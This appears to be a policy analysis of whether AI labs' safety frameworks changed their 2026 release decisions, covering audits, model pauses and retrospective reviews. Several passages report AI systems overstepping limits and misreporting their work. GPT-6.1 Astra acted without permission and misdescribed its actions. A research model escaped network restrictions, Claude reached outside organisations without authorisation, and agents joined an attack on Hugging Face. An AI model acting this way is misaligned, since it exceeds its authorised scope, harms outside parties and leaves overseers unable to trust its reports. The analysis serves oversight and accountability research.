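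Goodfire's position is more awkward because its work for OpenAI is closer to consulting than to auditing, though it may well help make OpenAI's models safer. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

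Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that anyone moving between a developer and an auditor wait before starting the new job. They also suggest standard terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body to supervise auditors, similar to the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. OpenAI's protocols already have sections on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But the company still negotiates separately with each assessor, and the terms in the table differ considerably.

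The teams are also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to miss what it has no time to read. Apollo's six people will have 24 person-months at OpenAI if they all work there full time. The two researchers in the summer pilot had about six person-weeks between them.

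Krell's objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. Six people cannot search every training run for bad behaviour. But a company makes a limited number of major release decisions in a year, and one or two experienced auditors could probably reconstruct each of them. For that work, being able to see the original proposals and speak to the people who wrote them matters more than the number of auditors.

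Companies have good reasons to limit access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In August, the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. These risks justify careful handling of model weights and training methods, but they are a weaker reason to withhold a sales team's target launch date for a model already on sale.

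The two companies' redaction rules differ in how they treat an abandoned launch date. Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture from METR's reports. The date does not obviously belong to any of these categories, unless it came up in a conversation with lawyers. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could include almost any rejected plan.

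A publication rule further limits what Apollo can report from interviews at OpenAI. If a product manager said that the Preparedness Framework had delayed her team by six weeks, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. The rule protects readers from rumors, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the testimony that would be most useful for judging the framework's effect. If OpenAI refused to confirm the statement, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

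Redactions are much less damaging when evaluators disclose whether the missing information affected their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Transluce plans to report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its findings. It will also give the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one oversight body will see the material withheld from the public.

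### Audit duties in Illinois and the White House Accord

So far, developers have chosen their own embedded evaluators and negotiated the terms. Illinois's SB 315 imposes audit duties from 2028. Mandatory audits prevent a company from skipping one in a year when it expects a bad result. But an audit that checked only compliance would not show whether the framework changed the company's decisions.

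Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI has linked its embedded assessments to the Accord, under which it says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI cited the Accord and not Altman's earlier pledge, which suggests to thezvi that it is retreating from the pledge.

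As OpenAI describes it, a company could keep this promise by having outsiders test its monitors and filters, even if they never looked at how its leaders decide on a release. An auditor under either the Accord or the Illinois law would learn more about a framework's influence if the audit terms also required the company to hand over the first dated proposal for each major launch.

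## Public announcements of delayed, restricted and withheld models

Until auditors can ask for those first proposals, outsiders must rely mostly on what companies choose to announce. An announcement records a date and an action, but it usually omits the plan the company abandoned, and it may give only one of several reasons for the decision.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed a series of costly decisions about their models between April and September 2026. An analyst can check each decision for the four parts of an override: a dated plan, a clause that conflicted with it, a different outcome, and grounds for ruling out other causes.

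### OpenAI's pause on Astra work

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights.

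Of these cases, OpenAI's slowed release of Astra has the clearest framework clause. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

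OpenAI's response was milder than a halt, because work that met the new requirements continued. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that the framework asks only for extra safeguards during development when a company forecasts that a model will reach that level. Alternatively, it could argue that the new requirements were the missing standard, so the duty to halt ended once it had written them. If a company can satisfy the clause by writing a standard overnight, the clause is only as strict as that standard. The new requirements did have some effect, since according to OpenAI a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold eleven days later.

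In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its safety framework again before any of its models became Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September 2026, named Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model but still linked to the April 2025 version. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation. But that version lists detailed security controls only for the High level, so outsiders had no Critical standard to compare with OpenAI's new requirements.

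The weakest part of the case is the evidence that OpenAI had planned an earlier release date. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of "their plans to delay the release", which implies an earlier date, but Axios described the timing of the release as unclear. Astra's system card is dated 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Outsiders can't tell how many of those days were due to the delay without knowing the original date.

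The Hugging Face breach is the main other possible cause. Comparing models helps separate its effects from those of the August finding, because the breach concerned all of OpenAI's strongest models and the finding concerned only Astra. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It extended monitoring to all other tool use only for Astra, so the August finding probably caused that extension. The strictest security controls are harder to attribute because OpenAI also applied them to cyber-related work on other models.

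Even so, a company that learns its model can break into hardened systems has good reason to isolate it, whether or not a clause in its policies requires that. OpenAI also seems to have been slowing its research already. At the Black Hat security conference earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

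It is also unclear who applied the framework that night. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks and divided its subjects among senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Either way, a record of the August decision should exist, because the framework commits OpenAI to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. If that record lists the Astra work planned for the following weeks and gives the clause as the reason for stopping it, the pause was an override.

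### Restricted access to Astra's cyber abilities

When OpenAI classified Astra as a Critical model, it also limited who could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A small group of testers would get access first, followed by defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme. OpenAI said this was because such a capable model needs protection against both malicious users and its own unauthorised actions.

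The relevant clause of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to be in place before release that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework lists limiting access to trusted users as one possible safeguard, alongside training the model to refuse and monitoring its use. OpenAI therefore had to adopt adequate safeguards, but it chose to limit access.

OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. For developers using OpenAI's API, a flagged task would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that this was more disruption than it ultimately intends.

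OpenAI might have accepted that friction even without its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic had restricted its own strongest cyber model in April without any framework requirement, so OpenAI had a precedent and would have looked reckless by comparison if Astra had helped attackers. The law could also explain the restriction. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its safety practices fit California and EU law, although OpenAI says some of its Preparedness Framework practices go further than the law requires. A product plan for Astra from July would be the most useful document here. If it offered the full cyber abilities to every paying customer, the later restriction was a real change.

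### The two-week training pause

OpenAI at first linked its two-week pause in reinforcement learning to both the breach and the Astra evidence. On 1 September it said the pause followed the breach and was meant to harden its training systems. It had restarted the large paused run on 28 August, while a few smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures.

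Judging by the dates, the breach is the more likely cause of the pause. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause in the past tense. If the two weeks were over by then, they began no later than 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Staff may have seen worrying test scores earlier, since the evaluations had been running for several days, but the company had not yet made a finding that would trigger the clause.

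In a second incident, on 20 September, a research model in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

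This time the trigger was a containment failure rather than a new finding about capabilities, which makes it more plausible that the July breach would have been enough to cause the earlier pause. The comparison is imperfect because by September OpenAI had a model it rated as Critical, its framework required it to protect such models during development, and it had publicly promised to be stricter. The order that began the first pause, with its date and reasons, would largely settle whether the breach was enough.

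### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was due in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for how it described its work to users, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In tests, it had sometimes continued without asking permission, tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, and misreported its actions.

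The public evidence of an abandoned plan is better here than for Astra. The Journal gave a month for the launch and named the products, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and the outcome clearly differed from that plan. But the evidence doesn't link the change to a specific clause of the framework. Jain was describing alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend, whereas the framework's thresholds concern what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous model, has separate chapters for alignment and preparedness.

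The two subjects overlap. The framework requires protection against a Critical model's own misbehaviour, and evidence that the model follows instructions and does not deceive people can count towards meeting that requirement. OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so it would probably have rated GPT-6.1 Astra the same way. The Safety Advisory Group could have decided that such poor alignment left the safeguards inadequate, and that would make this an override. Jain did not describe it that way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the company holding back when it needs more time to meet its "safety standards".

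Product quality is the main alternative explanation for OpenAI's decision. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product even if it could never cause a disaster. But Jain said the model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks, which customers want, so OpenAI gave up something of value. The timing also had political advantages. OpenAI had disclosed the September containment failure three days earlier, though that involved a different model, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

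Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra set OpenAI back, but only to a limited extent. OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model for use in later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a sibling model called GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the withheld model and was released on the same day as its system card, OpenAI's next top model arrived between 17 and 47 days late, depending on the planned October release date.

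In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles part of the complaint about GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have found the problem much milder this time, but outsiders can't check that without knowing the pass mark for release. A release review for GPT-6.1 Astra would show whether the framework stopped the model if it recorded the pass mark, its source and the date OpenAI set it.

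### Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to a limited group of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic reasoned that this ability would help defenders, but would also help attackers if everyone had access.

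Anthropic states in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) that its decision to limit the release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The version of the policy that took effect in February no longer referred to cyber operations. Anthropic also assessed the dangers that the policy does cover and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It expected the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though with substantial uncertainty.

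A company is more believable when it says its policy didn't influence a decision than when it says the policy did, because companies like their policies to look effective. The earlier worked example started from a 30% chance that a framework had changed a launch, or odds of about 0.43. Suppose Anthropic would have published this footnote 2% of the time if the policy had required the limit and 30% of the time if it had not. The odds then fall to about 0.03, a probability of about 3%. These inputs are invented, but any sensible ones would also lower the probability.

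The footnote rules out only a requirement, so people hired to carry out the policy, or tests they designed for it, might still have helped Anthropic notice the danger. In February the company also took a new precaution, spending 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before opening an early version to widespread internal use, because it worried that the model might damage the company's systems.

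A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* says the footnote could mean either that the policy failed to restrain a dangerous release or that the danger was of a different kind from those the policy addresses. Both readings fit the facts. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company failed to publish a discussion of the model's risks when its policy required one. If that is right, Anthropic breached its policy over the same model on which it made an expensive voluntary sacrifice.

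Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales. In June, it released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners without the relevant safeguards. Anthropic gave concern about attacks as its reason for restricting access, and it also had reputational and legal reasons to do so. A restricted launch also attracts attention and needs less computing capacity. A launch plan written before the cyber tests would show whether Anthropic had ever intended a general release in April, and therefore how much it gave up.

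### Anthropic's training environments and Meta's Muse model

Anthropic's other costly decision of 2026 seems to have been a response to incidents. In July it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News. On 31 August, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are the simulated settings in which a model attempts its training tasks.

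An override is unlikely here because Anthropic's policy requires a delay in only two situations, and neither involves a failure to contain a model during tests. The internal order for the pause would show whether anyone cited the policy anyway.

Meta's case is the hardest to assess. The Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay supported his argument that companies can restrain themselves, so he had a reason to mention it and perhaps to make it sound more principled than it was. "Safety and security" could mean that the model crossed a threshold in Meta's framework, but it could equally mean that the product leaked user data or was too easy to trick. Meta's go/no-go record for the launch would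 have to show the original date, the test result and the framework clause behind the delay, if there was one.

### When other motives are enough

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview at considerable cost, although its policy did not require it to. A company can therefore make a costly safety decision without a framework requiring it. This weakens the case for crediting a framework even when one of its clauses does apply, because the company might have made the same choice without it.

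Suppose companies were deciding how to release 100 models with cyber abilities like Astra's. With a clause in force, they would restrict 95. Without one, they would still restrict 40, out of fear of attacks, lawsuits or bad publicity. The clause would account for 55 of the 95 restrictions, or about 58%. If companies would restrict only five models without a clause, it would account for 90 of the 95, or about 95%. This assumes that a clause never makes a company less careful. Nobody knows the true figures, but the Mythos decision is evidence that companies would restrict some models without a clause, and perhaps many.

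One decision at Anthropic is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do, because OpenAI has different leaders, customers and investors. The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant, provided that no framework clause required it. A company that restricts a model while its rivals are behind may also reconsider when one of them is about to release something similar, which is when a binding clause would matter most. To be evidence that a framework worked under such pressure, a record would have to show that someone with authority wanted to go ahead with the release, and none of these announcements does.

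Only the two restrictions on Astra were based on a framework threshold. Both companies' training pauses followed containment failures, GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped because of alignment tests, and Anthropic's policy did not cover the danger from Mythos Preview. The pause on Astra work comes closest to an override because a clause applied and development changed course, but there is no dated plan and no way to rule out the other causes.

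| Decision | Stated reason | Framework clause | Visible cost | Main rival cause | Document that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some Astra work, 7 August | Could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities | Halt development until Critical standards exist | Many workloads still on hold after 11 days; extra monitoring | Hugging Face breach; the danger itself | Safety Advisory Group's record of the decision |
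| OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber abilities, 1 September | Critical designation | Sufficient safeguards before release | Fewer users for the advanced abilities; interrupted legitimate work | Reputation, law and Anthropic's precedent | Astra product plan from July |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks, announced 18 August | Hugging Face breach and early Astra evidence | None named as requiring the pause | Two weeks of training on models meant for release | The breach alone | Order that began the pause |
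| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Exceeded its authorised scope and misreported its work | None named | October launch; successor perhaps 17 to 47 days later | Product quality | Release review with the pass mark and its source |
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Cyber abilities useful to attackers | None; Anthropic says the policy did not require it | About two months of general sales | Fear of attacks, reputation and legal exposure | Launch plan from before the cyber tests |
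| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, announced 31 August | Better alignment and security | No applicable duty to delay | Several weeks of some training | Unauthorised access during tests | Internal order for the pause |
| Meta delays a Muse model, disclosed in September | Safety and security concerns | None identified | A later launch, of unknown length | Product quality or ordinary security faults | Go/no-go record for the launch |

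## Retrospective reviews by developers and outsiders

In a retrospective review, someone goes back over a company's past decisions and judges what the safety framework contributed to them. When a company announces a delay, it still has a launch to protect. A year later the rejected plan is out of date, and the company can more easily say what it would otherwise have done.

The fullest insider account dates from 24 February 2026, when Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy and published an assessment of how the earlier versions had worked. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who had led the rewrite, published a much longer account the same day, speaking only for himself.

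### Anthropic's assessment of its own policy

Anthropic compared the policy's results with what it had hoped for in 2023. It had wanted the policy to make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and to encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It had also expected the capability thresholds to create agreement about risk. Once a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

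Anthropic claims success on the first hope, citing mainly the ASL-3 standard. It says it developed its classifiers to comply with the part of the standard that covers misuse. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and describes the burden on its operations as reasonable.

Anthropic also claims that its policy influenced its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies now use classifiers against biological weapons much like Anthropic's. This slightly weakens the case that the policy led Anthropic to build its own classifiers. If companies with different policies ended up with similar classifiers, Anthropic might have built them without its policy. Or the others may have copied Anthropic, in which case its policy had an effect well beyond the company. Records of when and why each developer began to fund its classifiers would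 help to separate these explanations.

Agreement about risk mostly did not develop as hoped, because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models came to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

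The ASL-3 safeguards were therefore a precaution. More than nine months after Anthropic activated them, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence of high risk. This uncertainty makes the case more useful as evidence of the framework's influence, because a company that finds a clear danger has plenty of reasons to act even without a framework. A company that adds safeguards when its own evidence is ambiguous is more likely to be following a rule. Anthropic's rule required it to show that a model was still well short of the threshold. Fear of lawsuits could also make a company cautious, so the argument is only suggestive.

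### How the policy made jailbreaks harder

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic "would not have achieved" its level of resistance to jailbreaks without something very much like its policy. He limits this claim to the dangerous uses that the strongest classifiers cover.

Anthropic's researchers developed a method called Constitutional Classifiers, and he says they gave it priority largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

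Once the method worked, many departments had to cooperate to put it into use. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap and fast, and update the products whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that sell Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. These people had different managers and different views of what was dangerous. Karnofsky expects that, without a common goal, some teams would have made the work a priority and others would not, and that these gaps would have weakened the whole system.

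The policy supplied that goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in many of the decisions that could affect it and met regularly with people from the departments involved. Karnofsky, who reported to the officer, advised on many of the questions teams raised.

In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a safeguards report explaining to its board and the public why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky worked on the report and found that gathering the information in one place showed where the company's defences were weakest. Afterwards, when somebody proposed exempting a customer or changing a classifier, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. Anthropic could still make the change, but anyone who wanted it now needed a reason that would look acceptable when published.

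Friction of this kind would show up in records of the exemptions that people requested, which Anthropic presumably has. An investigator could compare those requests with requests to relax safeguards that the report did not cover. If staff withdrew or narrowed a larger share of the requests they would have had to explain publicly, that would support Karnofsky's account.

He is unsure whether the result justified the effort. The classifiers protect against a serious danger, but he does not think it is the worst one AI poses, and the people involved could have worked on something else.

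### A mixed verdict on security

Karnofsky says the policy also led to a concerted effort to secure the company, with mixed results. Much of that effort went into limiting how quickly data can leave Anthropic's systems. Model weights are very large files, so slowing the transfer makes a thief easier to catch. He thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, and that it was good for the company to hire and build more security capacity. But he worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from the many small, dull improvements that protect against all kinds of attack. He accepts some of the blame because he stressed weight security himself in the past.

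Employees also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even skilled technical staff with authorised access from stealing a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover theft by such people, and Anthropic wrote that reading into the policy shortly before it released Claude Opus 4.

He believes Anthropic would probably have met the easier reading even without the limits on outgoing data. If so, that reading cannot explain why the company built them, though the stricter reading or ordinary caution about theft might. A reviewer would need the project's early planning documents to find out which standard the engineers were trying to meet. The example also shows that a vague clause can influence people who read it in its strictest sense, and that a later clarification can remove that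 influence.

### The pressure to find that thresholds were not crossed

Karnofsky's criticism is sharpest for the levels above ASL-3. Readers generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed attackers at those levels. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the security ready in time unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models heavily enough to have a similar effect.

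ASL-3 was a demanding but reachable goal that had made people work faster. He says the urgency disappeared with the next level, where the choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

One reason for the rewrite was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a higher threshold had been crossed. Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, if he is right about the pressure, attaching strict requirements to a threshold can weaken the test for whether it has been crossed.

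Version 3.0 removed most of that consequence, and Karnofsky expected honest assessments to become easier to write. METR provided an early check in the autumn, when it compared Anthropic's August Risk Report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public text "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In the same review, METR called it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the threshold for automated research.

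The finding has more than one explanation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had competitors, so it may have had other reasons to prefer a low estimate. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. One understated report does not prove that pressure caused the understatement, but it suggests that removing the threat of a pause is not enough to make a company's assessments reliable.

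### Safeguards and release dates

Karnofsky's examples of success all concern safeguards and priorities. He describes what Anthropic built, who worked on it and which requests met resistance. He does not identify a release that the policy delayed or cancelled.

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections on the same day. The company may have finished the classifiers early and launched when it had always intended to, or it may have held the model back until they were ready. In the first case, the policy may have changed the product a great deal without changing the launch date. Everything that Anthropic and Karnofsky have published is consistent with both explanations, and only a launch plan from before the classifiers were finished could show which is correct.

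Karnofsky does not believe that any leading developer will unilaterally pause or significantly slow down because of a policy like Anthropic's. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal when he helped METR develop the idea for such policies in 2023. The goals were to get companies to work faster on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

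He wrote this before the pauses and delays of later 2026. None of them clearly refutes him, since each may have had a cause other than a framework. The slowdown of work on Astra is the most promising counterexample, but outsiders do not know how far it set back development.

### How much the insider account is worth

Karnofsky's account is much better evidence than a press release. He describes a specific mechanism in enough detail for colleagues to contradict him. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 with the policy as his main responsibility, so he was close to the decisions. He also admits failures that a press release would probably have left out.

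However, some of those admissions helped Karnofsky defend the decision to drop the commitment to pause. He said that the commitment had distorted the company's judgement and would never have produced a pause anyway, which made dropping it easier to justify. He also said that the policy's real force came from goals that everyone knew the leadership supported, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap he was introducing relies on goals of that kind. He had helped to design both the original approach and its replacement, so he had reason to see value in each. He is candid about his role and may well be right on every point, but readers cannot tell how far the case he was making shaped his account.

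His most persuasive remarks do little to support either policy. He doubts that the work on jailbreaks was worth the resources it took, and he thinks his earlier emphasis on protecting weights may have been a mistake.

A more serious weakness is that neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky published the research plans, budgets or exemption records behind the claims. People are poor judges of what would have happened without something they use every day. For example, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in METR's autumn assessment, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising only about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5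 to 2.8.

The two figures measure different things. An employee can finish her own tasks 12 times as fast while the company waits for computing capacity or a decision. But a reviewer who had only the employees' estimates would have reached a very different conclusion about how much AI had changed the company's progress. The claim "We would never have built this without the policy" is the same kind of estimate, so a reviewer should check it against evidence other than memory.

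### The reviews of the Hugging Face incident

Outsiders can do some of that checking. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited METR to investigate how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. They agreed on the terms on 29 July. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation was separate from the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system.

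The investigation covered seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such inquiries in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh and also set the period, 26 June to 13 July. The reviewers could not query the model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and they spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

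At first OpenAI gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which it had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. The reviewers objected that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some overlapping with the first set, from a simpler search for any agent that used the main message board. METR revised its report substantially. To check how complete the new set was, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

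OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, whereas METR's private report contained more than a hundred. METR was able to state that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

METR accepted computing credits that it valued at roughly $400,000 but, as usual, took no payment. Its reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this influenced their judgement while they drafted and negotiated the text, but they stand by their findings. Critics answered that a review cannot be independent when the company controls both the redactions and future invitations, and some called for the kind of access that government investigators have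 after a plane crash.

The review's main limitation for a study of safety frameworks is its scope. The agreement excluded from the review the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs. The reviewers examined in detail why agents joined the attack, but not why managers let the tests continue.

OpenAI published its own account, *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on the same day. METR had not seen it and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI records at least one relevant decision. On 27 June, after an alert led staff to suspicious activity by agents in an evaluation, on-call employees advised that there was no need to stop the run. In describing the episode, OpenAI does not give their reasons or say which rules they consulted. It acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but it limits the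 report to technical lessons and leaves its response procedures to a separate review that was still under way.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the investigation and the repairs. The advisory group also oversees the Preparedness Framework, so it would be an awkward judge of whether the framework had worked. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI hired it to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. That arrangement is common after a breach and could let OpenAI claim legal privilege over some of the work.

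### More access, heavier redaction

METR's assessment at Anthropic in the autumn was more thorough. Over about 11 weeks, the evaluators received internal data and interviewed employees, and they were free to state their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

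Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was warning about. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood in relation to its policy.

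His defence is reasonable for research methods but would be much weaker for the history of a release decision, because a rival learns little from knowing that Anthropic once planned to launch a model in April.

| Review (2026) | Subject | Main evidence | Who could cut the text | Release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Karnofsky, February | How the policy had worked since 2023 | Experience of insiders; no internal documents published | Anthropic and Karnofsky, each for their own text | General account; no delayed release identified |
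| OpenAI, August | Technical causes of the Hugging Face incident, and repairs | Internal logs and transcripts | OpenAI | Not covered; review of incident response left for later |
| METR at OpenAI, August | Behaviour of the agents | About 1,300 transcripts, messages and nine researchers | OpenAI, for non-public information | Outside the agreed questions |
| METR at Anthropic, November | How far AI had sped up research | Internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, and interviews | Anthropic, for non-public information | Not a main question |

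### Designing a review of release decisions

None of these reviews was designed to measure whether a framework had changed a company's releases. A review with that purpose could combine methods from all of them, and Halden can again serve as the example.

Halden should fix the review's start date and the period it covers before it knows how the year will go. Its framework might schedule a review of every decision from one calendar year to begin on 15 January of the next. Anthropic published its assessment together with a new policy, so the assessment also had to justify the change. A fixed date would prevent that and stop a company from waiting for a year that makes it look good. A few weeks or months after the period ends, most launch plans will have lost their commercial value, but people will still remember the arguments.

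The review must cover every go/no-go decision in the period, including those about internal use, exemptions and models that never reached the market, because a selected sample can mislead. OpenAI had selected METR's 285 transcripts in good faith for signs of an intrusion, yet the fuller set led to substantial revisions. A company that selected its best examples of restraint would mislead a reviewer far more.

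The reviewer could also adapt METR's random check by drawing dated items at random from records that staff created without the review in mind, such as bookings of computing capacity and messages in which staff promised customers a launch date, and looking for the matching decision in Halden's list. If 59 random items all have a match, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the list covers at least about 95% of such items.

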